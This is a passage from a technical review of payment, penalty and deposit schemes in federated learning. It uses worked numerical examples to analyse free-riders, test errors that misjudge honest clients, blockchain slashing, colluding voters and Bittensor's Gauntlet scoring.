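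None of these models includes a free-rider, and the payment rules can reward one. A free-rider that returns the model it received sends an update of zero, which has the smallest possible length. Under the rule of Chakarov and colleagues, if two other clients train and each send an update with a squared length of 4, the free-rider receives 4C and the other two pay 2C each. The paper's theorem excludes this case by assuming that clients can enlarge their updates but not shrink them.

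The distance rule has the same weakness late in training, when honest updates are mostly noise around zero. If four honest clients send 2, −1, 1 and −2 and a free-rider sends 0, the average is 0. With C = 1, the free-rider receives 2.5, more than anyone else. A server that compares updates would therefore also need a test for missing work.

### Why honest clients can look poor

In the example with five clients, the one that sent 15 paid 14.5. It could have been a saboteur or a hospital whose patients differ from those of the other four, and the server would charge both the same amount because it receives the same numbers. Hong and Duan's rule has this problem too. If a client's model differs from the other four by 1.5 before it adds any noise, its expected squared distance rises from 0.80 to 2.24, almost as much as if it had quadrupled the variance of its noise.

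Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that honest clients may pay or receive large amounts through luck, and that clients expecting to be outliers may stay away. They recommend small penalties and advise against using the scheme with individuals. In their experiments, these chance amounts were small. They trained a model on handwritten characters from 3,597 writers, treating each writer as a client. When everyone was honest, 90 percent of the writers paid less than 0.006 in total at the highest penalty. By comparison, heavy noise from a third of the writers raised the model's loss by 0.042. On tweets, the corresponding penalty was 0.034. But handwriting varies less between people than, for example, diseases vary between hospitals.

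Comparing updates by length penalizes unusual clients less, because they pay nothing extra when their updates point in another direction. But a malicious client can reverse its update without changing the length.

Test data can also misjudge honest clients. Suppose a client has images of only two of the ten classes. After training, its model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on those two classes and 0.01 on the other eight. Its cross-entropy on balanced test data is

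0.2 · 0.105 + 0.8 · 4.605 ≈ 3.71

This client fails Commey and colleagues' test, although a model that guesses uniformly passes. Its update could still be useful, because averaging it with updates from clients that hold the other classes can produce a better model than any of those clients has alone. The clients in the paper's experiments had unequal mixes of classes. The average profit of honest clients quickly approached its maximum of 8, which suggests that most failures came early in training.

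A client with unusual data can get a high Shapley value. In the three-client example, client 3 has the weakest model but the highest score. This works only if the server's test data include the kinds of cases in client 3's data. If they contained only the kind of data that clients 1 and 2 hold, client 3 would appear to add nothing or even do harm.

Some schemes pay unusual clients less on purpose. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, want clients to collect data that match a reference mix of classes. They pay a client more if the gap in test loss between its model and that of a randomly chosen client is likely to be small. The payment formula estimates this gap from how far each of the two clients' data are from the reference mix, on a scale from 0 to 1:

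payment = f(Q / (Φ·δ² + Φ·δ′² + Υ))

Here δ is the client's distance from the reference mix and δ′ is the other client's. The server chooses Q, the constants Φ and Υ depend on the training, and f is an increasing function. A client that holds only one of ten equally common classes has a δ of 0.9. If the other client is perfectly balanced and Φ = 300 and Υ = 200, the low ends of the ranges that Pang and colleagues estimate, the value inside f is less than half of what it would be for a balanced client.

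Paying a client less for missing classes makes sense if the client can collect them. A clinic can't choose its patients, so it would just be paid less. A client's payment also falls if the server pairs it with an unusual partner. If the server measured the gap between partners directly instead of estimating it, two free-riders that both sent back the model they received would have no gap and would earn the most.

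### How much the scores vary

Pejo and colleagues scored the same five clients with GTG-Shapley and with ADP, which measures how closely the direction of a client's update matches that of the joint model. When clients held very different amounts and kinds of data, the client with 51 percent of the data received 56 percent of the total score under ADP and 19 percent under GTG-Shapley. The client with 6 percent of the data received 5 percent under ADP and 20 percent under GTG-Shapley. If a reward of 1,000 were divided according to these scores, the larger client would get 556 under ADP or 187 under GTG-Shapley.

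In another test, the researchers gave the clients similar data but replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. The next table shows each client's share of the total score. For the last column, the server replaced FedAvg with Krum, a robust aggregation rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbors.

| Chance that a label is replaced | ADP, FedAvg | GTG-Shapley, FedAvg | ADP, Krum |
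|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.215 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| 25% | 0.213 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| 50% | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.192 |
| 75% | 0.193 | 0.218 | 0.219 |
| 100% | 0.173 | 0.189 | 0.212 |

With FedAvg, ADP ranked the clients correctly, but the client with only random labels still scored 80 percent as high as the client with perfect labels. GTG-Shapley gave its highest score to the client with 75 percent noise, although its scores varied so much between runs that the differences between clients mean little. With Krum, ADP favored the two worst clients.

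GTG-Shapley also failed to pick out a client that flipped its labels. With FedAvg, that client scored about the same as the honest clients, and with Zeno, another robust rule, it scored the highest of the five. Pejo and colleagues explain that a robust rule weakens the harmful update, so the attacker appears to do little damage. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, however, Shapley scores did separate attackers from honest clients. Both experiments were small, but the newer one suggests that a server shouldn't fine a client based on an approximate Shapley score alone.

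Geimer and colleagues compared eight aggregation rules in more than 20,000 training runs, with three or five clients and four image data sets. They used each client's share of the data as its true contribution, which is reasonable only if a sample is worth the same whoever holds it. Most rules gave scores fairly close to these shares overall, and no rule was consistently best, though Krum was clearly the worst. But when clients held very different amounts of data, individual rewards disagreed by more than 10 percent on average, even with the best rules. When the amounts were nearly equal, the server would have done better to ignore the scores and pay everyone the same.

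*FedRandom* (2026) treats the scores from different aggregation rules as noisy measurements of one true contribution and takes their average. Averaging should reduce the variation between rules, but it can't remove an error that all the rules share, such as one caused by test data that lack a client's rare cases.

### Clients that manipulate their scores

Clients can also change the scores deliberately. Pejo and colleagues studied a client that tailors its update to the server's test data to raise its own score. In their experiment on census data, the client could see both the test data and the other clients' updates. Its GTG-Shapley score more than tripled when the clients' data were alike, and rose by about 39 percent when the data differed. The attack also improved the joint model's performance on the test data, so the harm falls on the clients that lose part of their reward.

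Another attack lowers a rival's score while leaving the joint model's performance almost unchanged. Competing companies might have a reason to try it, and Pejo and colleagues mention the drug makers that trained models together in the MELLODDY project. This attack needed only 1 to 3 percent of the server's test data, whereas raising one's own score required all of it.

Both attacks require an unusually well-informed client, such as one that runs the server or colludes with the network provider. A server can make these attacks harder by keeping its test data secret and encrypting the updates in transit. But secrecy prevents clients from checking their bills, so they have to trust the server's measurements.

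## How large a penalty must be, and who then stays away

When a server bases penalties on imperfect measurements, a harsher penalty keeps out more free-riders but also does more harm to honest clients who are penalized by mistake. ICL is convenient for studying this tradeoff because one number, the penalty multiplier γ, controls how harsh the penalty is.

### The break-even penalty

In ICL, an idle participant pays the base fee F. An active client pays close to γF if its model is poor and close to nothing if its model is good. Suppose the server picks each participant to train with probability ρ. A client whose model is always poor then expects to pay

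F(1 − ρ + ργ)

Wang and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 and tried three values of the multiplier γ. The expected fee is 2F at γ = 11, 11F at γ = 101 and 201F at γ = 2001.

Let Δ be the client's benefit from the shared model. The client stays out if the expected fee exceeds Δ, so the break-even multiplier is

γ = 1 + (Δ/F − 1)/ρ

The idle fee already takes F out of the client's benefit. The penalty has to take the rest, and it can do so only in the fraction ρ of rounds in which the server tests the client. With a base fee of 0.10, as in the earlier example, the break-even multipliers are:

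| Client | Benefit Δ | Server tests 1% | Server tests 10% | Server tests all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-rider that returns the old model | 0.20 | 101 | 11 | 2 |
| Honest client with very little data | 0.50 | 401 | 41 | 5 |
| Client that sends random parameters | 1.70 | 1,601 | 161 | 17 |

ICL measures a client's benefit as the gap between the joint model and the client's own, so the clients with the worst models gain the most and need the largest penalty. At γ = 11 and a test rate of 10 percent, the free-rider just breaks even, but the client with random parameters expects a profit of 1.50. That client still expects 0.60 at γ = 101, and of the three multipliers only γ = 2001 keeps it out.

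The difference grows as training slows down. Suppose a round lowers the test loss by only 0.01 and the base fee shrinks in proportion, to 0.005. The free-rider's benefit shrinks too, so its break-even multiplier is still 11. But random parameters still have a test loss about 1.5 higher than the old model's, so the client that submits them now gets a benefit of 302 times the base fee, and its break-even multiplier is 3,011. Even with γ = 2001, that client would rejoin unless the server also raised its price per unit of gain.

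A saboteur probably benefits less than this, but an honest client with little data could realistically benefit a lot. A clinic with a handful of patients cannot train a good model alone, so it has more to gain from a joint one than a large hospital does. A penalty that deters free-riders can therefore also keep away the clients that need the federation most.

Wang and colleagues address the concern that their scheme widens the gap between strong and weak clients. They argue that rewards should follow contributions, and that weak clients can still use the joint model if they are willing to pay. But the server picks active clients at random, so a weak client can't choose to stay idle and pay only F. If the multiplier is above the client's break-even value, joining is unprofitable.

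### What a wrong verdict costs an honest client

Now suppose that the server's test wrongly fails an honest client with probability q. The client expects to pay

F(1 − ρ + ργq)

With γ = 2001 and an error rate of 1 percent, this is 2.9F, compared with 0.9F if the test never made a mistake. The client leaves when the expected fee exceeds its benefit, which happens when

q > (Δ/F − 1 + ρ) / (ργ)

The table shows the highest error rate that an honest client will accept when ρ is 0.1.

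| Client's benefit | γ = 11 | γ = 101 | γ = 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.05% |
| 2F | any rate | 10.9% | 0.55% |
| 5F | any rate | 40.6% | 2.0% |

Clients with good models of their own gain the least from joining, so they are the first to leave. The honest client in the earlier example, whose benefit was equal to F, would stay at γ = 2001 only if it failed the test less than once in about 2,000 attempts.

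A single wrong verdict does even more harm in ICL's algorithm, because each simulated client predicts its next fee from only the last round in which it trained, rather than averaging over many rounds. After a wrong verdict at γ = 2001, an honest client expects to pay 201F and quits. Since it is no longer training, no new result replaces the bad one, and it comes back only if the joint model improves enough or the server changes its prices or its cut-off. With an error rate of 1 percent and a test rate of 10 percent, about one honest client in ten would receive a wrong verdict at some point in the experiments' 100 rounds.

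A real organization might also dislike the risk itself. If every round is worth 0.10 to a client, 100 rounds are worth 10, while one wrong verdict at γ = 2001 costs it 200. Many organizations would refuse a contract with a one-in-ten chance of a penalty twenty times as large as their total possible gain.

Clients with unusual data are misjudged much more often, because their models can fail a test on balanced data in every round. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all 100 clients the same kind of data.

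### When no penalty works

The multiplier has to be high enough to deter bad clients and low enough to keep good ones. If bad clients always fail the test, a suitable γ exists only when

q ≤ (Δ_good/F − 1 + ρ) / (Δ_bad/F − 1 + ρ)

This condition doesn't depend on the multiplier, so if the server's test makes more mistakes than this, no penalty can separate the two groups. For a good client with a benefit of F and a bad one with a benefit of 17F, the limit is 0.6 percent when the server tests a tenth of the participants. It rises to 5.9 percent when the server tests all of them, because honest clients then never pay the idle fee. More frequent testing can therefore separate the groups when a harsher penalty can't, but testing everyone requires every participant to train in every round. The server can also approach the higher limit by cutting the idle fee and raising γ to compensate.

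Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, describe the same problem for penalties in general. They multiply the penalty by the rate at which audits flag a client and subtract the result from the client's payoff. Suppose that, before penalties, a client earns 6 by working honestly and 10 by gaming the server's metric, raising its score while making the model worse. If audits flag 50 percent of gamers and 2 percent of honest clients, the penalty must be at least 4/0.48, or about 8.3, to remove the advantage of gaming.

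Kim and colleagues also define an upper limit, above which clients give up cooperation that would benefit everyone, such as sharing information that helps to calibrate the model. Suppose such cooperation earns each client an extra 1 but raises its chance of being flagged from 2 to 12 percent. Clients then stop cooperating at a penalty of 10, so any penalty between 8.3 and 10 deters gaming and preserves cooperation. If cooperation raises the chance to 22 percent instead, they stop at 5, and no penalty does both. Kim and colleagues state that the lower limit can never exceed the upper one, but the last example meets their assumptions and contradicts this. Their proof also allows for an empty range.

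Rewarding good work is less sensitive to test errors than fining bad work. Under the fixed reward of Commey and colleagues, an honest client with a training cost of 2 needs a reward above 2 if the test is always right, and above 2.02 if it errs 1% of the time. An honest client that fails the test by mistake loses only the reward and the 2 it spent on training. But the server must fund the rewards, and a free-rider that passes the test also collects them.

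### What the model loses when honest clients leave

In the running example, five clients with the same kind of data supply 100 samples each, and each has an error term of 2. If one leaves, the others' error term rises to 2.5. This also reduces what the federation is worth to each of them:

| Clients in the federation | Each client's benefit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 5.0 |

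Suppose the expected price of taking part is 7 and all five clients are willing to pay it. If a wrong verdict drives one client out, the other four are still willing to pay. If a second wrong verdict drives out another, the benefit to the remaining three falls below the price, and they leave too. Kim and colleagues call such chains domino-style exits and warn that a small change in the strength of a penalty can set one off.

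The loss is greater when the client that leaves has data nobody else has. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2023) studies clients that choose how often to take part. If a client joins a quarter of the rounds, the server gives each of its updates four times the normal weight, so on average the model moves as it would if every client joined every round.

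This correction makes training noisier. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on the model's remaining error that includes a term for each client, proportional to

(1 − p) / p

where p is the client's chance of taking part in a round. This ratio is 1 for a client that joins half the time, 9 for one that joins a tenth of the time and 99 for one that joins once in a hundred rounds. It has no upper bound as p approaches zero. A penalty that makes an unusual client join rarely therefore slows down training for everyone, and no reweighting can make up for a client that never joins. The proof covers simple models such as logistic regression rather than neural networks. The correction is also risky when some clients are malicious, because an attacker that joins one round in ten has each of its updates counted ten times.

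*On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning* (2023) examines clients that leave permanently once the model is good enough for them. Some of these exits are harmless, while others substantially reduce the final model's accuracy. Averaging the remaining clients' updates is not enough to prevent harmful exits, and even a harmless exit leaves the other clients with more work. A fee in every round gives clients another reason to leave early, because each further round improves the model less than the one before.

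### Clients that profit from the damage

The break-even formula assumes that a client's only reason to join is the model. Suppose an attacker also earns an average of B per round from the damage it does. The expected fee must then exceed Δ + B, and the break-even multiplier becomes

γ = 1 + ((Δ + B)/F − 1)/ρ

An attacker can do damage only in rounds when the server picks it to train. If one harmful update is worth b to the attacker, then B = ρb, and the multiplier has to rise by b/F however often the server tests. For a client that sends random parameters, with Δ = 1.70 and F = 0.10, the break-even multiplier is 1,161 if each harmful update is worth 100 and 2,161 if each is worth 200. A multiplier of γ = 2001 therefore keeps the attacker out in the first case but not the second.

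The server can estimate Δ from its test data, but it cannot observe b. The payments that Dorner and colleagues designed for competitors also depend on something the server cannot observe, which is how much a client values its rivals' error. With five clients, their penalty constant C must exceed one fifteenth if a client values each unit of that error at one unit of money. If the client values it 30 times as highly, C must exceed 2. The honest client whose unusual data cost it 14.5 in the earlier example would then pay at least 29.

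No penalty deters an attacker that ignores money, such as one using a hijacked machine whose owner is charged instead. Research on robust aggregation usually assumes the worst case, in which attackers collude and send whatever updates do the most harm. Dorner and colleagues note that these attackers keep the model's error above a minimum. This minimum depends on the attackers' share of all clients, so adding clients does not remove it if the share stays the same.

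A penalty can make matters worse when attackers ignore it. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are such attackers. If 20 of the 80 honest clients leave because of wrong verdicts, the malicious share rises from 20 to 25 percent. If half of the honest clients leave, it rises to 33 percent. A server that expects such attackers has to discard their updates, whatever it charges.

### The simulation with 50 arms

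Evidence on who actually joins is scarce. Wang and colleagues tracked participation in one simulation, but it involved no model training. It uses the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines, called arms, without knowing their average payouts. Here, each arm is a client that knows its own average payout and decides whether to join. The coordinator usually picks the arm with the best record and occasionally picks one at random. All participants share the payout.

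An arm pays 1 to take part. An arm that the coordinator picks pays another 5 if its payout is below 2 and receives 10 if its payout is above 4. Wang and colleagues simulated 50 arms over 150 rounds and repeated this 20 times. Arms with higher average payouts expected a profit, so they had a reason to join. The researchers report a larger total payout than in the same game without prices, because the coordinator wasted fewer rounds on weak arms.

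The paper's formula for who joins also applies to other arms. Suppose the best arm has an average reward of 5, and each arm's rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

| Arm's average payout | Expected price | Benefit from joining | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −7.4 | 0 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 4 | −1.2 |
| −2 | 6.0 | 7 | 1.0 |

The weak arm with an average of 1 stays out, but the much worse arm with an average of −2 joins, because the surcharge never exceeds 5 while the benefit of sharing the best arm's payout grows as an arm's own average falls. The simulation drew the averages from a bell curve, so extremely bad arms were probably rare, but an attacker in federated learning can make its model as bad as it likes.

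The table also shows that rewards can make up for bad luck. The arm with an average of 3 sometimes pays out less than 2, but it is equally likely to pay out more than 4, and the reward for that more than covers the surcharge. ICL's fee for federated learning has no such reward as long as the base fee is positive, so an honest client's good luck never makes up for its bad luck.

The formula also counts the surcharge in full, although an arm pays it only when the coordinator picks that arm. If all 50 arms joined and the coordinator chose at random in one round out of ten, it would pick a given weak arm about once in 500 rounds. The surcharge would add only 0.01 to that arm's expected price. An arm with a benefit of 3 would join unless the surcharge reached about 1,000.

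Wang and colleagues report the joint model's accuracy in their federated learning experiments, but not how many clients of each type joined. High accuracy does not show whether the penalty drove away only the malicious clients or many honest ones too, because all the clients had the same kind of data and losing some honest ones would have done little harm to the model.

### Other evidence on participation

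Luo and colleagues pay clients to participate instead of using fines to keep them away. The server has a fixed budget and offers each client its own price per unit of participation. A client's cost is a constant times the square of its participation rate. If a client has a cost constant of 50, gets no benefit from the model and is offered a price of 50, it does best by joining half the time, which earns it 25 at a cost of 12.5.

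The server offers higher prices to clients with unusual or plentiful data, and to those with high costs, which would otherwise join too rarely. Clients that value the model highly receive less, and some pay the server. In simulations with 40 clients, none paid when no client valued the model for its own sake, three paid when the average client's interest in it was moderate, and five paid when that interest was very strong.

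The researchers tested the prices on 40 Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers. On handwritten digits, training with these prices reached a target loss in 926 seconds, compared with 1,384 seconds when prices were proportional to the amount of data and 1,969 seconds when all prices were equal, with the same budget in each case. The results support setting prices client by client, but the devices took part at rates the researchers had calculated from the theory, so the experiment did not test whether clients respond to prices as predicted. The server also knew every client's costs and interest in the model, and no client cheated.

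Clients may leave even when joining is free. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, simulated clients that accept the joint model only if it beats their own on data they have set aside. Otherwise they train alone and send nothing. When the clients' data differed, FedAvg's first joint models were worse than many clients' own, so those clients rejected them. The server then received fewer updates and produced even worse models.

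Their method, FedUCA, is meant to break the spiral without money. Each client tells the server how changing the weight of its update in the average would affect the joint model's accuracy on that client's data. The server then looks for weights that keep as many clients as possible satisfied. In the table, participation and accuracy are percentages, and "FedAvg, forced start" means that every client had to take part in the first five rounds.

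| Data set | FedAvg participation | FedAvg accuracy | FedAvg, forced start: accuracy | FedUCA participation | FedUCA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.3 | 16.63 | 47.70 | 53.0 | 66.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.6 | 4.05 | 33.50 | 54.0 | 42.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.4 | 53.26 | 77.60 | 53.0 | 83.18 |

Losing clients can evidently raise a model's error far more than it does in the running example. Participation and accuracy don't always move together, though. On CIFAR-10, a version of FedUCA that used one set of weights at a time kept 29 percent of clients and reached an accuracy of 63.80, only three points less than the full method, which kept 53 percent. Yashwanth and colleagues assume that clients report honestly, and they included no attackers. The results still matter for penalties, because a client whose own model is already better for it than the joint one will leave at any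 positive price.

Payments between clients do not solve this problem by themselves. Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault simulated the payment scheme of Murhekar and colleagues, which shares data costs among clients. After 200 rounds, between 79 and 100 percent of clients had done worse overall than if they had trained alone. With a strict cap on each client's losses, training collapsed in 56 of 57 runs, because clients hit the cap before the joint model was useful.

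Their remedy starts with a period without a cap and also lets each client adapt the model's final layer to its own data. In a typical round after the opening period, 94 to 100 percent of clients did at least as well as they did training alone when their data were fairly similar. When the data were very different, the figure on CIFAR-10 was 88 percent, compared with 14 percent without these measures. On MNIST it was only 43 percent, because some clients already had perfect accuracy on their own data and the federation could not improve their results. These figures do not measure how many clients quit.

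Charging fees from the first round would add to these early losses. The server could waive the fees during an announced opening period, but the model improves fastest then, so free-riders would get the largest gains for nothing.

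## Collecting fees and penalties in practice

In ICL, every participant receives the new model before the server calculates what each one owes, so a client that owes 200 can keep the model and stop replying. The server's operator can sue a hospital that signed a contract, but not an anonymous account. If a client can leave without paying, the server can count on collecting only the money it already holds.

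### What a deposit can secure

A deposit therefore caps the penalty the server can collect. In the earlier example, with a base fee of 0.10 and a test rate of 10 percent, a client that sends random parameters stays out only if the penalty is at least 16.10. If the server announces that penalty but holds a deposit of only 5, the client expects to lose 0.50 per round from its deposit and pay 0.09 in idle fees, for a benefit of 1.70, so it joins. One fine uses up the deposit, and the server then has to demand a new one or let the client continue without one.

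A client can also escape its unpaid debts and bad record by registering under a new name. Unless the server can tell who is behind each account, banning a client achieves little, because a client that is caught loses only its deposit and any fee for registering again.

Suppose a free-rider gains 0.20 per round, and the server tests a tenth of the participants in each round and expels anyone it catches. The free-rider lasts ten rounds on average and gains 2 under each name. An entry charge of slightly more than 2 per name would make this unprofitable, and an honest client that gains 0.10 per round over 100 rounds would still keep almost 8 of its 10. But a free-rider could join once, in the last round, and get the finished model. To prevent this, the charge would have to rise as the model improves, and honest latecomers would have to pay it too.

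Deposits also keep out honest clients that are short of cash. At ICL's largest multiplier, γ = 2001, a fine is about 200, so the deposit must be about 200 to cover it. An honest client that gains 10 over the whole of training must put up that money at the start, even if it never pays a fine. If it borrows the 200 at 10 percent a year for six months of training, the interest is 10, its entire gain. A large hospital with money in the bank gives up much less. A smaller deposit would let the poorer client in, but it would also deter fewer attackers.

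### An agreement on a shared ledger

Competing organizations may not trust anyone to set prices or hold money for them. In *A Blockchain-Empowered Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Tang, Peng and Wong (2024) replace the coordinator with a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that none can change it alone. The blockchain runs a smart contract, a program that acts automatically when preset conditions hold. In an example from Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, a contract divides 100 tokens among clients whose updates improve accuracy by at least 2 percent.

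The payments follow the rule that Tang and Wong proposed in 2021. The organizations form a circle, and each one's transfer per round is the next one's price minus the price of the one after that. In each step of the negotiation, every organization sends the smart contract its price and the number of rounds it wants, and the contract shares these with the others. Each organization then calculates how many rounds would suit it best, with a penalty for straying from what the others want, and moves its request part of the way there. It also adjusts its price according to the difference between the requests of the two organizations before it in the circle.

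Suppose that three organizations want 60, 40 and 50 rounds, and that a difference of one round changes a price by 0.01:

| Organization | Rounds it wants | Change in its price | Change in its transfer per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| B | 40 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| C | 50 | +0.20 | 0 |

A wanted the most rounds and now receives 0.30 less for each, so it will ask for fewer. B will ask for more. The negotiation ends when no request changes by more than a small threshold. Each organization must then provide enough computing power for the agreed number of rounds. After training, it pays or receives its transfer for each completed round.

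The contract also works out who should pay whom. Every blockchain payment has a fee, so to keep the number of payments low, the contract first matches organizations whose amounts cancel out and then settles the smallest amounts that remain. This never takes more than twice the minimum number of payments. In simulations, it took up to 21.6 percent fewer payments than a simpler method that settled debts in order.

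Tang and colleagues prove that the negotiation converges to the equilibrium of the 2021 scheme, with the same guarantees for the group and its members. They also prove that no organization gains by using more or less computing power than it agreed to. Slowing down reduces the number of rounds for everyone, and the transfers already make the agreed number the best one for each organization, so an organization that slows down only loses money. The proof does not cover fake training, so a free-rider that returns the old model on time can still collect its transfer.

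Payment also depends on goodwill, because the organizations pay after training, when all of them have the finished model, and Tang and colleagues describe no deposit. The contract can calculate a debt, but it cannot collect money it doesn't hold. The ledger records what each organization agreed to, which could help in court. A deposit would suit this scheme better than it would suit ICL, because the organizations know the size of each debt before training starts. An organization that agrees to pay 4 per round for 50 rounds owes 200, which the contract could collect in advance.

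The researchers also built the system on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Ten organizations took 1.11 hours to agree, and each additional organization added about 12.6 steps to the negotiation. Training lasted only 60 seconds in their settings, but they point out that real projects take one to ten days. They timed the negotiation but did not test what happens when an organization refuses to pay.

### Deposits that other clients can take away

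Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, require deposits, and clients vote on who loses them. Taking a deposit as punishment is called slashing, a term from blockchains whose members put up money as a guarantee of honest behavior. FLock.io, a company that combines blockchains with AI, partly funded the work.

In each round, the system randomly picks some clients as proposers, who train the model and upload updates, and others as voters. Each proposer and voter stakes a fixed number of tokens. The blockchain averages the updates, and every voter tests the average on its private data. In the experiments, a voter accepts the new model if it scores at least 95 percent of the previous round's score.

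If most voters accept, the proposers get their deposits back, along with any tokens that earlier proposers lost. If not, the system discards the update and all the proposers lose their deposits. In both cases, the voters in the minority lose their deposits to those in the majority. A client that can no longer afford a deposit loses access permanently.

The voters judge only the average, so a malicious proposer gets its deposit back if the average is still good enough. If it isn't, the honest proposers lose their deposits too. In each round of the experiments, five of the 50 clients proposed and the other 45 voted. If five of the 50 are malicious, about 42 percent of rounds include at least one malicious proposer, and if 20 are, 93 percent do.

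In a simulation where clients predicted loan defaults and a tenth of them were malicious, voters first rejected an update around round 32. Larger deposits removed malicious proposers sooner, but they also removed honest proposers sooner when many clients were malicious. Every client began with 64 tokens, so two rejections at the largest deposit, 32 tokens, were enough to empty a client's balance.

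The voting rule also allows a slow attack, since voters compare each model only with the previous one. If attackers reduced accuracy by 4 percent of its current value in each round, the model would pass every vote, but accuracy would fall from 97 to about 64 percent after ten rounds.

### What colluding judges can do

Dong and colleagues prove that dishonest voting loses an average of 0.31 deposits per vote, assuming that every possible share of dishonest voters, from none to all, is equally likely. A dishonest voter loses its deposit if it is in the minority and takes a share of the honest voters' deposits if it is in the majority.

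But colluding voters know how many they are, so they can vote honestly when they are in the minority and lie only when they have a majority. Under the proof's assumption, this strategy gains an average of 0.19 deposits per vote. Suppose five voters each deposit 8, and three of them collude to reject a good update. The two honest voters lose 16 in total, and each colluder gains 5.33. The honest proposers also lose their deposits, which go to later proposers, who may be colluders. Honest clients that run out of tokens have to leave, which makes it easier for the colluders to get a majority in later votes.

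The paper assumes that fewer than half of all clients are malicious, which rules out a permanent malicious majority but doesn't prevent one on a small panel. If 40 percent of a large population is malicious, a random panel of five has a malicious majority 32 percent of the time. In the experiments, almost every client voted, so the 20 malicious clients could never outvote the rest. The researchers tested dishonest voters only alongside honest proposers, and those voters ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds. Every client voted honestly in all later experiments, so the researchers never tested whether colluding voters could protect a poisoned update.

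Opening extra accounts weakens the assumption further, because it is about accounts rather than people. One attacker could outvote 50 honest clients by opening 51 accounts. This costs 3,264 tokens if each account has to buy 64 tokens, and nothing if new accounts get their tokens for free, as the simulated clients did.

The scheme can also punish an honest voter whose data are unusual. Suppose an update helps most hospitals but makes the model worse for a hospital with different patients. This hospital votes against the update, as the rules require, and loses its deposit to the majority.

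### Networks that pay strangers to train

Some live networks already pay strangers for training work. The largest body of evidence comes from Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. It has many subnets, each with its own task, where miners do the work and validators score it. Validators must stake tokens, and those with more stake have more influence over the scores.

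In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet, the scoring system they ran on one subnet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. The participants, called peers, trained on public web text that the system assigned. This is an easier setting than federated learning because the validator can see the data. Anyone could join without approval, and the paper describes no entry fee or deposit for peers.

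Gauntlet measures how much a peer's update lowers the model's loss on random text. Because these scores fluctuate from round to round, the validator turns them into rankings and keeps a running rating for each peer. Lidin and colleagues note that a peer can free-ride by copying someone else's update before the deadline, or by registering several times and uploading the same update under every name. To counter both, the validator gives each peer its own text and checks whether the peer's update lowers the loss more on that text than on other text. A copied update usually doesn't, so the copier's score stays near zero.

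A peer's pay rises with the square of its lead over the lowest score. If the lowest score is 0, one peer with a score of 10 has a weight of 100, while ten peers with a score of 1 each have a combined weight of 10. This gives an owner of ten processors a reason to run one strong peer instead of ten weak ones.

Gauntlet cuts part of a peer's score by a quarter each time the peer uploads late, sends the wrong format or falls out of step with the shared model. Five failures in a row reduce that part to 24 percent of its original value. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes Gauntlet as "slashing" weak peers, but the published algorithm only reduces their future rewards and lets them keep what they have already earned.

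The finished model performed about as well as one that the researchers trained centrally. Both scored 51.0 percent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and the finished model scored 59.2 percent on a set of easy science questions, against 58.9 percent for the central model. The training loss also fell faster than the central model's in the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues suggest that the payments led peers to process more data or improve their settings, but they could not measure how much data each peer used. They don't report how many peers tried to cheat.

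In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) then used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for LLaMA-2-70B.

On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and the system used 16.9 of those updates. The system accepted at most 20 updates per round, so at least 4.4 peers would have missed out on average even if all of them had trained honestly, and the difference therefore doesn't measure free-riding. At least 70 accounts contributed over the whole run, but accounts can change owners, so this doesn't show how many people took part or whether anyone returned under a new name. The operators also expected each peer to have at least eight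 Nvidia B200 processors, which was a practical barrier to entry.

### Who controls the scores

On Bittensor, the validators who score other peers' work have more at stake than the peers who do it. Several validators can score the same peers, and the network combines their scores to limit the influence of outliers, as long as no group holds most of the stake. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, checked this condition using almost two years of public records, up to February 2025, from 64 subnets and 121,567 accounts. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of the accounts held 51 percent of the stake. A few large holders could therefore easily collude to control the scores, though the records do not show that they did.

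Miners' rewards also correlated more strongly with their stake (0.50 to 0.80) than with validators' scores for them (0.10 to 0.30). Part of the correlation with stake may arise because miners that earn more can stake more. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which competes with Bittensor, but anyone can check the records. Bittensor changed how it values subnets the day after their data end, so the figures may no longer hold.

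In the version of Gauntlet that Lidin and colleagues ran in 2025, the validator with the largest stake chose whose updates went into the model, so cheating might not require a group of colluders.

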